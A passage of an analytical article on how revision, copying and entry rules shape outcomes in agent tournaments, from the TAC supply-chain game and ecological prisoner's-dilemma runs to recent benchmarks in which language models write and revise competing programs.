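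The exception was Walverine, the University of Michigan's agent, which calculated prices from an economic model of supply and demand. Its predictions were as accurate as those of the machine-learning agents, which had trained on past games. Data about the field was therefore useful but not essential for this part of the task. (Walverine came fifth of the eight finalists, so accurate predictions weren't enough to win.)

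Revision had a much larger effect in the 2003 supply-chain game, as Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, describe. Six agents bought components, assembled personal computers and sold them over a simulated year of 220 days. Suppliers charged less when they had more free capacity. If $b$ is a component's base price, $A$ is the supplier's free capacity up to the delivery date and $C$ is its nominal capacity over the same period, the price was

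$$b\left(1-\frac{A}{2C}\right).$$

On day 0, the first day, all capacity was available and every component cost half its base price, so an agent could save a lot by ordering most of its components for the year at once. But if every agent did this, they all committed to their orders before customer demand was clear. When demand turned out to be low, they had to cut their prices to sell the computers made from those components.

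The University of Texas agent, TacTex, ordered this way in its first qualifying game, asking every supplier for 8,000 of each component. It averaged $33.65 million in profit per game, the highest of the qualifying round. By the second seeding round, a few weeks later, most agents were buying heavily on day 0, including all nine that finished above Deep Maize, Michigan's entry in this game.

The Michigan team had designed Deep Maize to respond to demand during the year, which was of little use if everyone bought components at the start. Before the second semifinal, the team programmed it to request 85,000 units of each component from each supplier by day 30. This was 170 days' worth of production, so no supplier could deliver it on time. But the rules required the supplier to reserve capacity for its offer, which blocked orders the supplier handled later that day. Deep Maize then accepted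 only a partial delivery of at most 14,000 units. The team had never tested this tactic against other entrants.

Deep Maize came second in its semifinal heat, with an average profit of $15.28 million. In the other heat, where no agent blocked early orders in this way, all six agents lost money on average. Three of those agents played against Deep Maize in the final. TacTex went from an average loss of $15.54 million to a profit of $5.02 million, Botticelli went from a loss of $4.83 million to a profit of $3.33 million, and WhiteBear reduced its loss from $9.58 million to $3.45 million. RedAgent won the final with $11.61 million, ahead of Deep Maize with $9.47 million.

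These figures suggest that blocking early orders helped other agents as well as Deep Maize. They are not conclusive, because each round had only nine games, customer demand varied at random, and the mix of opponents changed. They also do not show that Deep Maize had become better at running a supply chain, since its revision worked by changing the conditions that every agent faced.

### Empirical game-theoretic analysis

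Researchers can test such an explanation by running combinations of strategies that did not occur in the tournament. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) describes a method for doing this and applies it to agents from the 2005 and 2006 tournaments.

1. Choose the strategies and list the combinations. Six players choosing among six strategies can form 462 combinations, if it doesn't matter which player uses which strategy. Jordan and colleagues reduced this to 56 by assigning strategies to pairs of players, so that the game has three players in effect.
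2. Simulate every combination many times. They used 2,110 valid games, with at least 28 for each combination.
3. Estimate each strategy's payoff in each combination. They averaged the profits after adjusting for customer demand, so that an agent didn't get credit for playing in a year with many customers. They also discarded games in which any agent failed to send the server a message on six or more days.
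4. Search for equilibria. For each combination, they calculated how much a player could gain by switching strategy while the others kept theirs.

In symbols, if $s$ is a combination, $u_i(s)$ is player $i$'s payoff and $s_{-i}$ is the other players' strategies, the largest possible gain is

$$\varepsilon(s)=\max_i\max_{s_i'}\big[u_i(s_i',s_{-i})-u_i(s)\big].$$

If $\varepsilon(s)$ is zero, the combination is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player gains by changing its strategy alone. If $\varepsilon(s)$ is small, the combination is an approximate equilibrium. The search can also include mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among several strategies with fixed probabilities.

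An earlier analysis of the 2003 game varied only how Deep Maize bought components on day 0. According to Jordan and colleagues, it confirmed that aggressive early buying was "an equilibrium of sorts" and bad for everyone's profits. While the others bought early, an agent had little reason to stop, even though all of them would have earned more if they had all stopped. When the analysis included the blocking strategy, there was a new equilibrium in which every agent made more money. This supports the Michigan team's account of the tournament and shows that entrants can all end up worse off after a series of revisions that each made sense for the entrant making it.

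The organisers regarded the incentive to buy early as a design flaw. They raised storage costs in 2004, but agents kept buying early, and a further analysis found that no reasonable storage cost would have solved the problem. In 2005 the organisers changed how suppliers behaved, which seems to have worked much better.

Among the 2005 agents, Jordan and colleagues found no equilibrium in which each player used a single fixed strategy. From any combination of strategies, repeatedly making the most profitable switch eventually led to a cycle of three combinations. If teams had kept replacing their agents with the best available reply, they might therefore have kept returning to the same agents without any lasting improvement. The researchers did find an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and they used a similar one as a stable set of opponents for comparing the 2006 agents.

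An equilibrium of this kind covers only the strategies the researchers simulated, and a new strategy can upset it, as Deep Maize's did in 2003. The simulated agents also differed from some of the tournament entries. TacTex, which had the top score in both tournaments, learned from one game to the next when it competed, but the simulations used versions that started each game afresh.

### Training against a known field

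Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) took revision close to its limit in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They trained strategies against more than 170 known opponents, using algorithms that repeatedly alter a strategy and keep changes that raise its average score. One strategy used a table to choose each move based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Each of these six moves is either cooperate or defect, so the table has $2^6 = 64$ entries for the algorithm to set.

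The trained strategies won the standard tournament against the whole collection. This shows how much a strategy can gain when its designer can practise without limit against opponents that don't change in response. It is weaker evidence of how the strategies would perform against other opponents, because they had trained against much the same field they faced in the tournament. For instance, an opponent's first two moves help a trained strategy identify it, but what the strategy has learned about that opponent may not help against a newcomer that opens the same way.

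The 2025 tournament with 272 strategies partly tests how trained strategies do against unfamiliar opponents, because many of the 1980 programs in it probably weren't in the training collection. Most of the leaders were products of machine learning. But most of the field came from the same library as the training opponents, so the trained strategies still had a large advantage.

### When language models revise the entries

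In several recent benchmarks, language models write and revise the entries, so researchers can repeat the process many times and give every entrant the same feedback.

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight models wrote programs for six games, including poker and Core War. Each pair of models played ten tournaments of 15 rounds in each game, or 25,200 rounds in total. Before every round, each model had up to 30 turns to edit its code. It could read the logs of earlier rounds but not its opponent's code, and it kept nothing between rounds except what it had saved in its files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating, followed by GPT-5 and o3.

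The models seldom turned a losing match around. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of rounds overall, but less than a third of those that followed a single loss. For o3, the figures were 65 and 26 per cent. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to an inability to adapt, but part of it is a selection effect, because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. For example, a model might play half its matches against a weak opponent, which it beats in 95 per cent of rounds, and half against a strong one, which it beats in 45 per cent. It would win 70 per cent of rounds overall but only 49 per cent of those after a loss, even if its play never changed.

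Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence that the models revised poorly. They used GPT-5 to review the records of the editing sessions. For every model except the two Claude ones, GPT-5 rated the edits in more than 65 per cent of rounds as unjustified by either the logs or any tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 tested their changes in only about one round in five. Three of the researchers checked 100 records by hand, and their majority verdicts matched GPT-5's in 88 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the question.

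Win rates in these tournaments can't show whether the programs improved in general. If both sides improve equally, each may win as often as before. The same problem affects an experiment in which three models could read the code that their opponent had used in the previous round. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points to 74.6 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 1.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.5. Curiously, GPT-5 looked at its opponent's code in only 12.8 per cent of rounds, compared with 99.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The main text gives the game as Core War and an appendix gives it as Halite. Halite seems more likely, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far ahead of GPT-5 in the main Core War results.)

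Yang and colleagues also tried the models against fixed opponents written by people, 58 for the game RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. Each model started with the weakest human program and revised it over seven rounds against each opponent, moving up the list as long as it kept winning. No model reached the top of either list. GPT-5 mini did best, reaching 57th place in RobotRumble and 260th in Core War, counting from the weakest, although it had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models when they played one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 43rd and 205th.

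This comparison can't show whether success against other models carries over to human-written opponents until it is clear whether a higher or lower place is better. Yang and colleagues call the two rankings "broadly consistent", which fits the numbers only if lower is better, but elsewhere they treat higher as better. If higher is better, the results would be striking evidence that success doesn't carry over. The models could also revise their code against each human opponent in turn, so the experiment doesn't test how a finished program performs against opponents it hasn't faced before.

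In *CATArena*, entrants get the match logs, the leaderboard and the other entrants' code after each round. The main experiments had four rounds, extended to seven for two of the tasks. One group of entrants was simple agents built on six models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and another was mostly commercial coding agents.

The benchmark's designers at least partly separated an agent's improvement from changes in its opponents by scoring each version of its program on its average win rate against all the other versions from every round. With six agents and four rounds, for example, there are 24 versions, each scored against the other 23. Every version therefore faces almost the same opponents, including old ones, so a rise in an agent's score means its later versions are better against that set. None of the opponents comes from outside the group, though, so this is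 only part of the test for general improvement.

The average score tended to rise over the rounds in Texas hold'em (correlation between score and round number of 0.75), gomoku (0.42) and bridge (0.24). In chess, later versions were usually worse than earlier ones (−0.74). Each correlation is based on only a few rounds. In hold'em, two agents dropped their own approach and copied another agent's, and the gap between strong and weak agents narrowed. A rise in average score may therefore reflect copying among agents as well as new ideas.

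The designers also compared second-round gomoku programs written with and without access to other agents' code. Only Claude's program improved on its first version with access, and only Gemini's improved without it. This is weak evidence about the effect of publishing code, because gomoku results varied a lot. When the designers repeated the first two rounds four times, the second-round rank of each of the six simple agents had a standard deviation of at least one place.

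Revision is even more closely tied to the opponent in open-source games, in which each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had one model, Kimi-K2, write both players' programs. The players played the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which they collect coins on a grid and can take coins meant for the other player. Each of the ten runs had ten rounds, and between rounds each player saw its opponent's previous program and the history of play. Some players were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

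GPT-4o classified only 9.9 per cent of the programs written after the first round as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The others contained features such as countermeasures, attempts at exploitation and copied logic. This is fairly direct evidence of fitting to the opponent, although it depends on one model's classifications. Some of the revisions may also have been useful against other opponents, since in the prisoner's dilemma the programs became simpler and moved towards variants of tit for tat. But the reported payoffs come from matches between these three kinds of player, all of which used the same model, so they don't show how the programs would do against unfamiliar opponents.

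All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be better at reading logs and testing changes, which could help them make general repairs but also help them fit a program to its current opponents.

### Choosing the rules for revision

Organisers decide how often entrants can revise, how much feedback they get and whether they see one another's code.

| Competition | When entrants can revise | Feedback | Other entrants' code |
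|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's tournaments | Once, between the two | Detailed analysis of the first tournament | Described, not supplied |
| TAC supply chain, 2003 | Between rounds | Logs of every game | Private |
| ANAC two-agent league, 2026 | Any time before the deadline | Rank on a leaderboard | Published after the event |
| Yang and colleagues | Before each of 15 rounds | Match logs | Hidden in the main experiment |
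| *CATArena* | Between rounds, usually four | Logs and leaderboard | Visible after each round |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Between ten rounds | History of play | Opponent's previous program visible |

Entrants can use detailed logs to find faults in their own agents, but also to learn how particular opponents behave. Organisers can limit this by giving full logs only for matches against stock agents, or by hiding opponents' identities. TAC hid identities in the preliminary rounds of its travel game, where it drew opponents at random. Entrants could work out who they faced in the later rounds, but Wellman and colleagues found only one agent, ATTac, that used this to predict prices.

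Entrants who revise often have more chances to fix errors and to tailor their agents to the other entrants. In the 2003 supply-chain game, a tactic spread quickly even though the teams didn't discuss it on the competition's message boards. Limiting uploads won't prevent all adaptation, because an agent may learn between games without any change to its code. If organisers want to score a fixed strategy, they also have to stop agents from carrying information from one match to the next.

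Publishing code lets entrants build on good ideas, but also design a program to beat a particular rival. In ANAC's supply-chain league, the 2025 entrants could study earlier agents' code and reports, and the game was the same as in 2024. Even so, according to Aydoğan and colleagues, the 2024 winner of one track was again the best agent in 2025, and the 2024 winner of the other scored 0.992, behind only one new agent, which scored 1.009. If those two winners had not changed, a year of access to published code produced little or no improvement in the best agents. If organizers publish code only after the event, researchers can still rerun old versions later, but entrants can't use the code to target a rival during the competition.

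Entrants have a reason to prefer fixes that work against a range of opponents if organisers freeze the entries and then play a final round against opponents that nobody has practised against. The Concordia Contest, a competition for language-model agents, similarly tested entries on held-out scenarios. Each final round needs new opponents, because once organisers publish detailed results, entrants can fit their programs to the old ones.

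Machine-learning contests have a related problem with leaderboards, which score entrants' predictions on a hidden test set. Suppose each example has one of two labels. An entrant can submit many sets of random labels, keep those that score above 50 per cent and combine them by majority vote. With $k$ sets and $n$ test examples, the combined prediction beats chance on the leaderboard by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, but it is no better than chance on new examples.

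Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a leaderboard that reveals less. It posts a new score only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it shows the old score again. Let $R(f_i)$ be the true error rate of submission $i$ on the population from which the test examples come, and let $R_t$ be the score on the leaderboard after submission $t$. With a suitable margin, the following holds with high probability for some constant $c$:

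$$\max_{t\le k}\left|\min_{i\le t}R(f_i)-R_t\right|\le c\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The posted score therefore stays close to the true error rate of the entrant's best submission so far, even if the entrant chooses each submission after seeing the earlier scores. The number of submissions matters little, because it affects the bound on the gap between the two only through its logarithm.

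This guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a competition between agents. It assumes that test examples are independent draws from one population, so that each submission has a single true error rate. An agent's true score changes when its opponents do, so its best score from last month may be a poor guide to how it would do today. The opponents aren't independent draws either, since their designers react to the same leaderboard and to one another. There are also far fewer opponents than examples in a typical test set. With 10,000 test examples and 100 submissions, the expression in brackets, raised to the power of one third, is about 0.11. With 39 opponents and the same number of submissions, it is about 0.6, which makes the bound almost useless for a score between 0 and 1.

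Organisers could still use the Ladder with a large, fixed panel of hidden opponents drawn at random from a defined population. The guarantee would apply to an entry's average score against that population, but not to its score against the other entrants. Organisers would also have to keep the match logs private, because the proof depends on entrants learning about the hidden test only from the posted scores.

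## What happens when successful entries are copied?

Copying can change which entry wins. As a winning entry spreads, it meets more copies of itself and fewer of the entries it beat, so one that won by exploiting weak opponents may run out of them. Researchers study this with an ecological tournament, which reruns a competition over many generations and gives higher-scoring entries a larger share of the field each time. Nobody revises an entry or submits a new one, so only the shares change.

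### How the shares change

Let $p_i$ be entry $i$'s share of the field and $S_i$ its score against that field. Its share in the next generation is

$$p_i'=p_i\,\frac{S_i}{\bar S},\qquad \bar S=\sum_j p_j S_j.$$

When entries are copied in proportion to their scores, an entry that scores 10 per cent more than the field's average increases its share of the field by 10 per cent in the next generation. Organisers who have the payoff table don't need to play any new matches, but they must recalculate every score in each generation because the shares have changed.

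The earlier field was 60 per cent always-cooperate, 20 per cent always-defect and 20 per cent tit for tat. Always-defect won the round robin with 34.8 points, compared with a field average of 26.52, so its share grows to 20 × 34.8 / 26.52 = 26.2 per cent. The table shows how the field changes from there, with the original competition as generation 0.

| Generation | Always-cooperate: share | Always-defect: share | Tit for tat: share | Always-cooperate: score | Always-defect: score | Tit for tat: score |
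|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 24.00 | 34.80 | 25.80 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 42.1% | 18.1% | 17.36 | 26.61 | 21.15 |
| 7 | 9.8% | 73.3% | 16.9% | 8.02 | 14.61 | 14.62 |
| 9 | 3.1% | 77.7% | 19.2% | 6.70 | 12.01 | 13.69 |
| 12 | 0.6% | 69.4% | 29.9% | 9.17 | 11.45 | 15.42 |
| 15 | 0.4% | 43.3% | 56.3% | 17.00 | 12.39 | 20.90 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 3.0% | 96.6% | 29.10 | 14.02 | 29.37 |

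Always-defect gets 50 points from an unconditional cooperator but only 10 from its own copy. By generation 7, most of the entries it can exploit are gone, and tit for tat, which gets 30 from its own copy, narrowly overtakes it in score. Always-defect keeps spreading for two more generations, because the few remaining cooperators score so badly that they pull the average below its own score, and then it collapses. The field's average score falls from 26.5 to 12.0 in generation 10 and recovers to 28.9 by generation 20.

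As a strategy spreads, its score against its own copies matters more. That score goes on the diagonal of the payoff table, so organisers who skip matches between copies leave the diagonal blank.

The outcome also depends on the starting shares. If the field starts with 75 per cent always-cooperate, 20 per cent always-defect and 5 per cent tit for tat, the round robin gives the same order of finish as before, but this time always-defect takes over permanently. Once the unconditional cooperators have gone, a tit for tat share of $t$ gives

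$$S_{\text{TFT}}=9(1-t)+30t,\qquad S_{\text{AD}}=10(1-t)+14t.$$

Tit for tat scores more only if its share, $t$, is above 1/17, or about 5.9 per cent. In the first field, its share never drops below 16.7 per cent. In the second field, it falls to 2.5 per cent by generation 7. By then always-cooperate has almost disappeared, and too few copies of tit for tat remain to support one another.

### Does reciprocity last?

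Axelrod ran an ecological tournament with the entries he had received. *Twenty Years on* (Hoffmann, 2000), a review of research on Axelrod's findings, reports that after 1,000 generations, strategies that reciprocate cooperation made up about 75 per cent of the field, and tit for tat had the largest share of any single strategy. As in the example, defecting strategies did badly because their victims died out and they increasingly met one another.

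This answers the objection that tit for tat might have won the round robin with points from weak entries that nobody would go on using. But the run reuses the same entries, so it is not independent evidence. Like Axelrod's hypothetical replays, it tests only the effect of changing the entries' shares.

In a later experiment, Axelrod allowed new strategies to appear. He used a genetic algorithm again, but the evolving strategies played one another instead of a fixed set of opponents. According to Hoffmann, defectors spread at first, then ran short of strategies to exploit, and conditional cooperators replaced them.

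This outcome may not last. In Hoffmann's own simulations, which ran for thousands of generations, cooperation and defection alternated. Unconditional cooperators can spread by chance through a field of tit for tat, because the two strategies score the same when nobody defects. With the payoffs in the worked example, a newly arrived defector scores higher than the rest of the field once unconditional cooperators exceed 44 per cent of it. An ordinary ecological tournament cannot produce this cycle, because an extinct strategy never returns.

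### A strategy that fails when everyone uses it

The winner of a trading tournament at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, depended even more heavily on other entrants. *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) compares the 30 programs that took part in 1990 and 1991. Researchers from several fields and people from industry submitted the programs, and each entrant's prize was proportional to their program's trading profits. According to the institute's announcement, entrants with internet access could play practice games before the event against one another and against the organisers' own programs.

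The programs acted as buyers and sellers in a double auction. Each buyer received its own values for the goods, and each seller received its own costs, but neither received the other's figures. Trading alternated between two steps. In the first, buyers could post bids and sellers could post asking prices. In the second, the buyer with the highest bid and the seller with the lowest asking price could each accept the other's offer.

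The winner, Todd Kaplan's program, stayed out of the bargaining until the highest bid and the lowest asking price were close together, then took the deal. It also stepped in if the market was about to close, according to *BSE* (2018), which describes a simulated stock exchange with a trader based on Kaplan's. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) notes that the second-place program used much the same approach.

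Rust and colleagues call the winning rule of thumb robust over a wide range of trading environments, and it beat programs that predicted prices statistically. The tournament itself gave little sign of a problem, since Miller, Palmer and Rust report that trading was nearly 100 per cent efficient. (Efficiency here means the profits that traders actually make, as a share of the most they could have made together.)

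Kaplan's program showed its weakness when the organisers let the more profitable strategies become more common. It did best when the types of trader were about equally numerous. Once it was in the majority, efficiency fell and the evolutionary process became a cycle of ups and downs, according to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*. The program waits for other traders to post prices it can accept. In *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions*, Posada and López-Paredes (2008) therefore describe Kaplan traders as parasites on the others, and point out that there is no trade if every trader is a parasite.

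A company that read only the original ranking might conclude that it should use Kaplan's program. That would be reasonable if only one company did so, but a poor choice if they all did.

Walsh and colleagues later applied an ecological rule to a market with Kaplan's program and two newer traders, GD and ZIP, which adjust their prices as they learn from the market. They found more than one stable outcome, and each strategy's starting share determined which one the market reached. When they moved a small part of the other two strategies' payoffs to GD, it came to dominate from most starting points. Payoffs in a real competition are estimated from a limited number of matches, so a modest error could also change the predicted winner.

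### Short runs and long runs

In 2011, readers of LessWrong, a discussion website, submitted 25 entries to a prisoner's dilemma tournament. The organiser counted identical entries once, leaving 21 strategies, and added one that moved at random. Each match lasted 100 rounds, and the entrants knew this.

The winner of the round robin played tit for tat with two changes. It defected for the rest of the match if its opponent defected before round 7, and it always defected in the last two rounds. A similar program came second, and one called Second Chance, which defected in the last three rounds, came third. Always-defect never lost a match but finished near the bottom on points.

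The organiser started the evolutionary tournament with 90 copies of each strategy and ran it for 100 generations. Always-defect, the random strategy and two others were extinct by generation 6. The top two programs kept their places, but a forgiving version of tit for tat took third place from Second Chance.

When the organiser added 11 strategies from readers of his blog, the original winner fell to about 15th in the round robin. It led again after 100 generations of copying, but had lost the lead by generation 1,000. By generation 600, only three strategies were left: the original winner with 932 copies, a strategy from the blog with 692 and Second Chance with 374. By generation 1,000, Second Chance had 1,374 copies and the other two had 625 between them.

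The scoring rules explain why. Mutual cooperation earned each player 4 points per round and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 7 and its victim 0. All three surviving strategies cooperated with one another until near the end, when Second Chance began defecting in round 98 and the other two in round 99. The table shows the points each row's strategy scores against each column's strategy.

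| | Defects in the last two rounds | Defects in the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the last two rounds | 394 | 390 |
| Defects in the last three rounds | 397 | 391 |

Once only Second Chance and the original winner remain, Second Chance scores more than the original winner does against either strategy, so it keeps spreading whatever their shares. Average scores then end up slightly lower, because two copies of Second Chance get 391 points each when they play each other, compared with 394 for two copies of the original winner. While the field was still varied, a few points at the end of a match mattered much less than how a strategy dealt with hostile or erratic opponents.

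The process stopped with Second Chance only because nobody entered a program that cooperated until round 96 and then defected. Such a program would score 394 against Second Chance and could have spread in turn. An ecological tournament can show which of the submitted strategies lasts longest, but the winner may be easy to beat with a strategy that no entrant thought of.

### Tournaments with language models

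*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven evolutionary tournaments in which language models chose each move as they played. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each. In the first six tournaments, a model from Google (Gemini) and one from OpenAI played alongside ten programmed strategies, including tit for tat. Each of the 12 entrants began with two copies, and play ran for five round-robin phases.

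After every phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, which makes successful strategies spread faster than they would without squaring. They then rounded to whole copies and adjusted the total back to 24. They also varied the probability that a match would end after each round. At 10 per cent, a match lasts nearly ten rounds on average, at 25 per cent about four, and at 75 per cent only 1.3, which leaves little time for retaliation.

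| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Final copies of Gemini | Final copies of OpenAI's model | Most numerous programmed strategy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
| Basic | 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for tat (3) |
| Advanced | 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Advanced | 25% | 2 | 2 | All tied (2) |
| Advanced | 75% | 16 | 0 | Suspicious tit for tat (8) |
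| Advanced, with a random player added back each phase | 10% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and generous tit for tat (4 each) |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move scored well and otherwise changes it. The Bayesian strategy estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply. Suspicious tit for tat is tit for tat with an opening defection.

The result was clearest in the 75 per cent tournament, where Gemini and suspicious tit for tat eliminated everyone else. Gemini cooperated on 2.2 per cent of its moves and OpenAI's model on 95.7 per cent, yet their average scores per move were similar, at 2.21 and 2.17. Payne and Alloui-Cros find this intriguing, but the two models faced different sets of opponents. OpenAI's model disappeared after the second phase, so it played only in the early phases, when some opponents still cooperated. Gemini also played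 in the later phases, when nearly everyone defected and got about 1 point per move.

The other results are weaker evidence. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, and match lengths varied at random. They suggest that the newer Gemini model made win-stay, lose-shift less successful in the second 10 per cent tournament. Gemini did score more against that strategy, averaging 37.65 points per match instead of 29.34. But only two of the 24 players were copies of Gemini, so chance or the change in OpenAI's model could also account for some of the difference.

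The apparent stability at 25 per cent may be partly due to rounding. A strategy with two copies gains a third copy only if it scores at least 11.8 per cent above the average, and drops to one only if it scores more than 13.4 per cent below. Smaller differences leave the field unchanged, though in a larger field they would add up over many generations. The experiment is too coarse to establish that the 25 per cent condition is an equilibrium "sweet spot", as Payne and Alloui-Cros call it.

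The seventh tournament started with four copies each of Gemini, OpenAI's model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian strategy and the random one. Gemini cooperated on 92.5 per cent of moves, up from 85.2 per cent in the comparable earlier tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this to mean that Gemini recognised opponents capable of reciprocity. A simpler explanation is that it faced fewer programs that defect without provocation, although it also cooperated somewhat more often after an opponent had exploited it. Gemini and the Bayesian strategy finished with six copies each, Claude with five and OpenAI's model with three.

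*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested newer models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 strategies meant to be aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral, and turned them into programs. The simulation began with 12 agents, each assigned one of these attitudes. In each 1,000-round match, an agent played a random strategy written for its attitude. At each step, the simulation copied one agent, chosen with a probability proportional to its score, and removed another at random, until all 12 had the same attitude.

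The next table gives the percentage of 500 runs in which the aggressive attitude took over, when the models wrote their strategies in response to a direct request. One starting field had four agents of each attitude, and the other had eight aggressive agents and two of each other attitude. In the columns with errors, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being switched to its opposite.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
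|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| Expected if scores had no effect | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Without errors, selection works strongly against aggression, even when aggressive agents start in the majority. With errors, the percentages are much closer to what chance alone would produce, so the starting shares largely determine the result. The wording of the request also affects the result. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its strategies for a real-world scenario such as a trade negotiation, the aggressive attitude, starting from a majority, took over in 65 per cent of runs without errors and 77 per cent with them.

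Zúñiga Bolívar sees the same difference between companies that Payne and Alloui-Cros found, with Gemini more aggressive and OpenAI's models more cooperative. In the table, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini have nearly equal figures when there are no errors. The simulations also never mix strategies from different models, so they can't show whether one company's agents would spread at the expense of another's.

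### Different rules for copying

Copying in proportion to score is an assumption about how people choose agents, and other assumptions can produce a different survivor. Suppose that 68 per cent of the field in the three-strategy example always cooperates, 20 per cent always defects and 12 per cent plays tit for tat. Under proportional copying, tit for tat eventually takes over. If the scores are squared, as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, always-defect takes over instead, because it grows so fast at first that tit for tat's share drops below the 5.9 per cent it needs to recover.

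People may not know everyone's scores. Posada and López-Paredes simulated markets in which traders chose among Kaplan's strategy, ZIP and GD. In some markets, traders imitated successful traders, and in others they relied on their own past results. When traders relied on their own results, prices always settled at the competitive level and the market was more efficient than with imitation.

The resources a strategy needs can also affect whether people adopt it. Tit for tat requires memory of the opponent's last move, whereas always-defect requires no memory. In simulations by Hirshleifer and Coll that Hoffmann reviews, penalizing strategies for complexity reduced the chances of cooperation. For agents built on language models, the corresponding cost might be the price of running the model, which none of these tournaments deducts from the score.

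## Who enters, and how do multiple or coordinated entries change the result?

Entrants in an open competition decide whether to take part, design their agents for the prize on offer, and sometimes submit more than one, so the entries are not a random sample of the agents that people could write. The clearest evidence concerns multiple entries. In 2004, one team took the first three places in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with programs that recognised one another, some of which gave up points to raise the others' scores.

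### Specialists, students and language models

Axelrod's first entrants were academics who had studied the game. *Axelrod's Round-Robin Contest in a Classroom Setting* (Yamamoto, 2024) describes a repeat of the tournament with students at Waseda University in Japan, many of them beginners at programming. Ten students submitted 11 programs, and Yamamoto added tit for tat and Random. Matches again lasted 200 moves, and each program also played a copy of itself.

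Tit for tat came fifth with 491 points per match. The winner, DWC, a variant of Downing's program that starts by cooperating, scored 538. HANTEI, a version of tit for tat that tries to detect random players, came second with 533. All six nice programs finished above the other seven.

Yamamoto concludes that beginners write much the same strategies as specialists and that Axelrod's results are robust. But the students had read Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, and six of their 11 programs used tit for tat in some form. This makes their contest weaker evidence about what beginners would write on their own.

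Yamamoto published the score of every match, so anyone can recalculate the averages for other sets of entrants. The ninth-placed program, TFTD, plays tit for tat but moves at random about a tenth of the time. If it had not entered, HANTEI would have won with 544 points to DWC's 538. The success of the nice programs depends less on who entered, since no single withdrawal would have put a program that wasn't nice above any of them.

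Entrants may also differ much more than students and professors do. Danassis and Goel (2025), in *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, ran 12 tournaments between 40 agents coded by language models and 17 coded by people. In each match, two delivery companies competed for 50 jobs. Both named the payment they wanted for a job, and the lower bid won it. Each company then had to plan routes for its two vehicles and deliver everything it had won. The company with the larger profit won the match. Every pair of agents met twice in each tournament, for a total of 38,304 matches.

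The table groups the published results by who wrote the agents. The baselines are simple agents written by members of a laboratory at EPFL, a Swiss university.

| Group | Agents | Average share of matches won | Best place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 | 73% | 1 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 67% | 6 | 47 |
| Baselines | 5 | 58% | 14 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 37% | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 33% | 22 | 50 |
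| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 31% | 17 | 57 |

Students' agents took the first five places, and 33 of the 40 agents coded by models finished below a baseline that makes the same bid for every job. But the researchers chose the students' agents for their results, taking the top eight from a 2020 class tournament and the four others that won most often against the baselines. A random selection of students' agents would probably have scored lower. The models' agents only had to run without bugs, however badly they played. The handling of bugs, however, favored the models. The researchers had the models fix their agents' bugs but left the students' code alone, and a student's agent that crashed lost the match.

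The winning student's agent would probably do well against a different set of entrants. It lost only 46 of its 1,344 matches, so even if all those losses were to other human-coded agents, it beat them at least 88 per cent of the time. A student's agent also came fifth, but that result is much less secure, because it had 1,158 wins and GPT-5's best agent had 1,145. Models wrote 70 per cent of the agents in the competition, and a different batch from them could easily reverse that order.

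Danassis and Goel also asked GPT-5 Pro to improve the winning student's code. The new version won 80 per cent of its matches and would have come tenth. This comparison doesn't depend on how they selected the students, but it rests on a single attempt. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so none of these results is good evidence about current models.

### What the prize rewards

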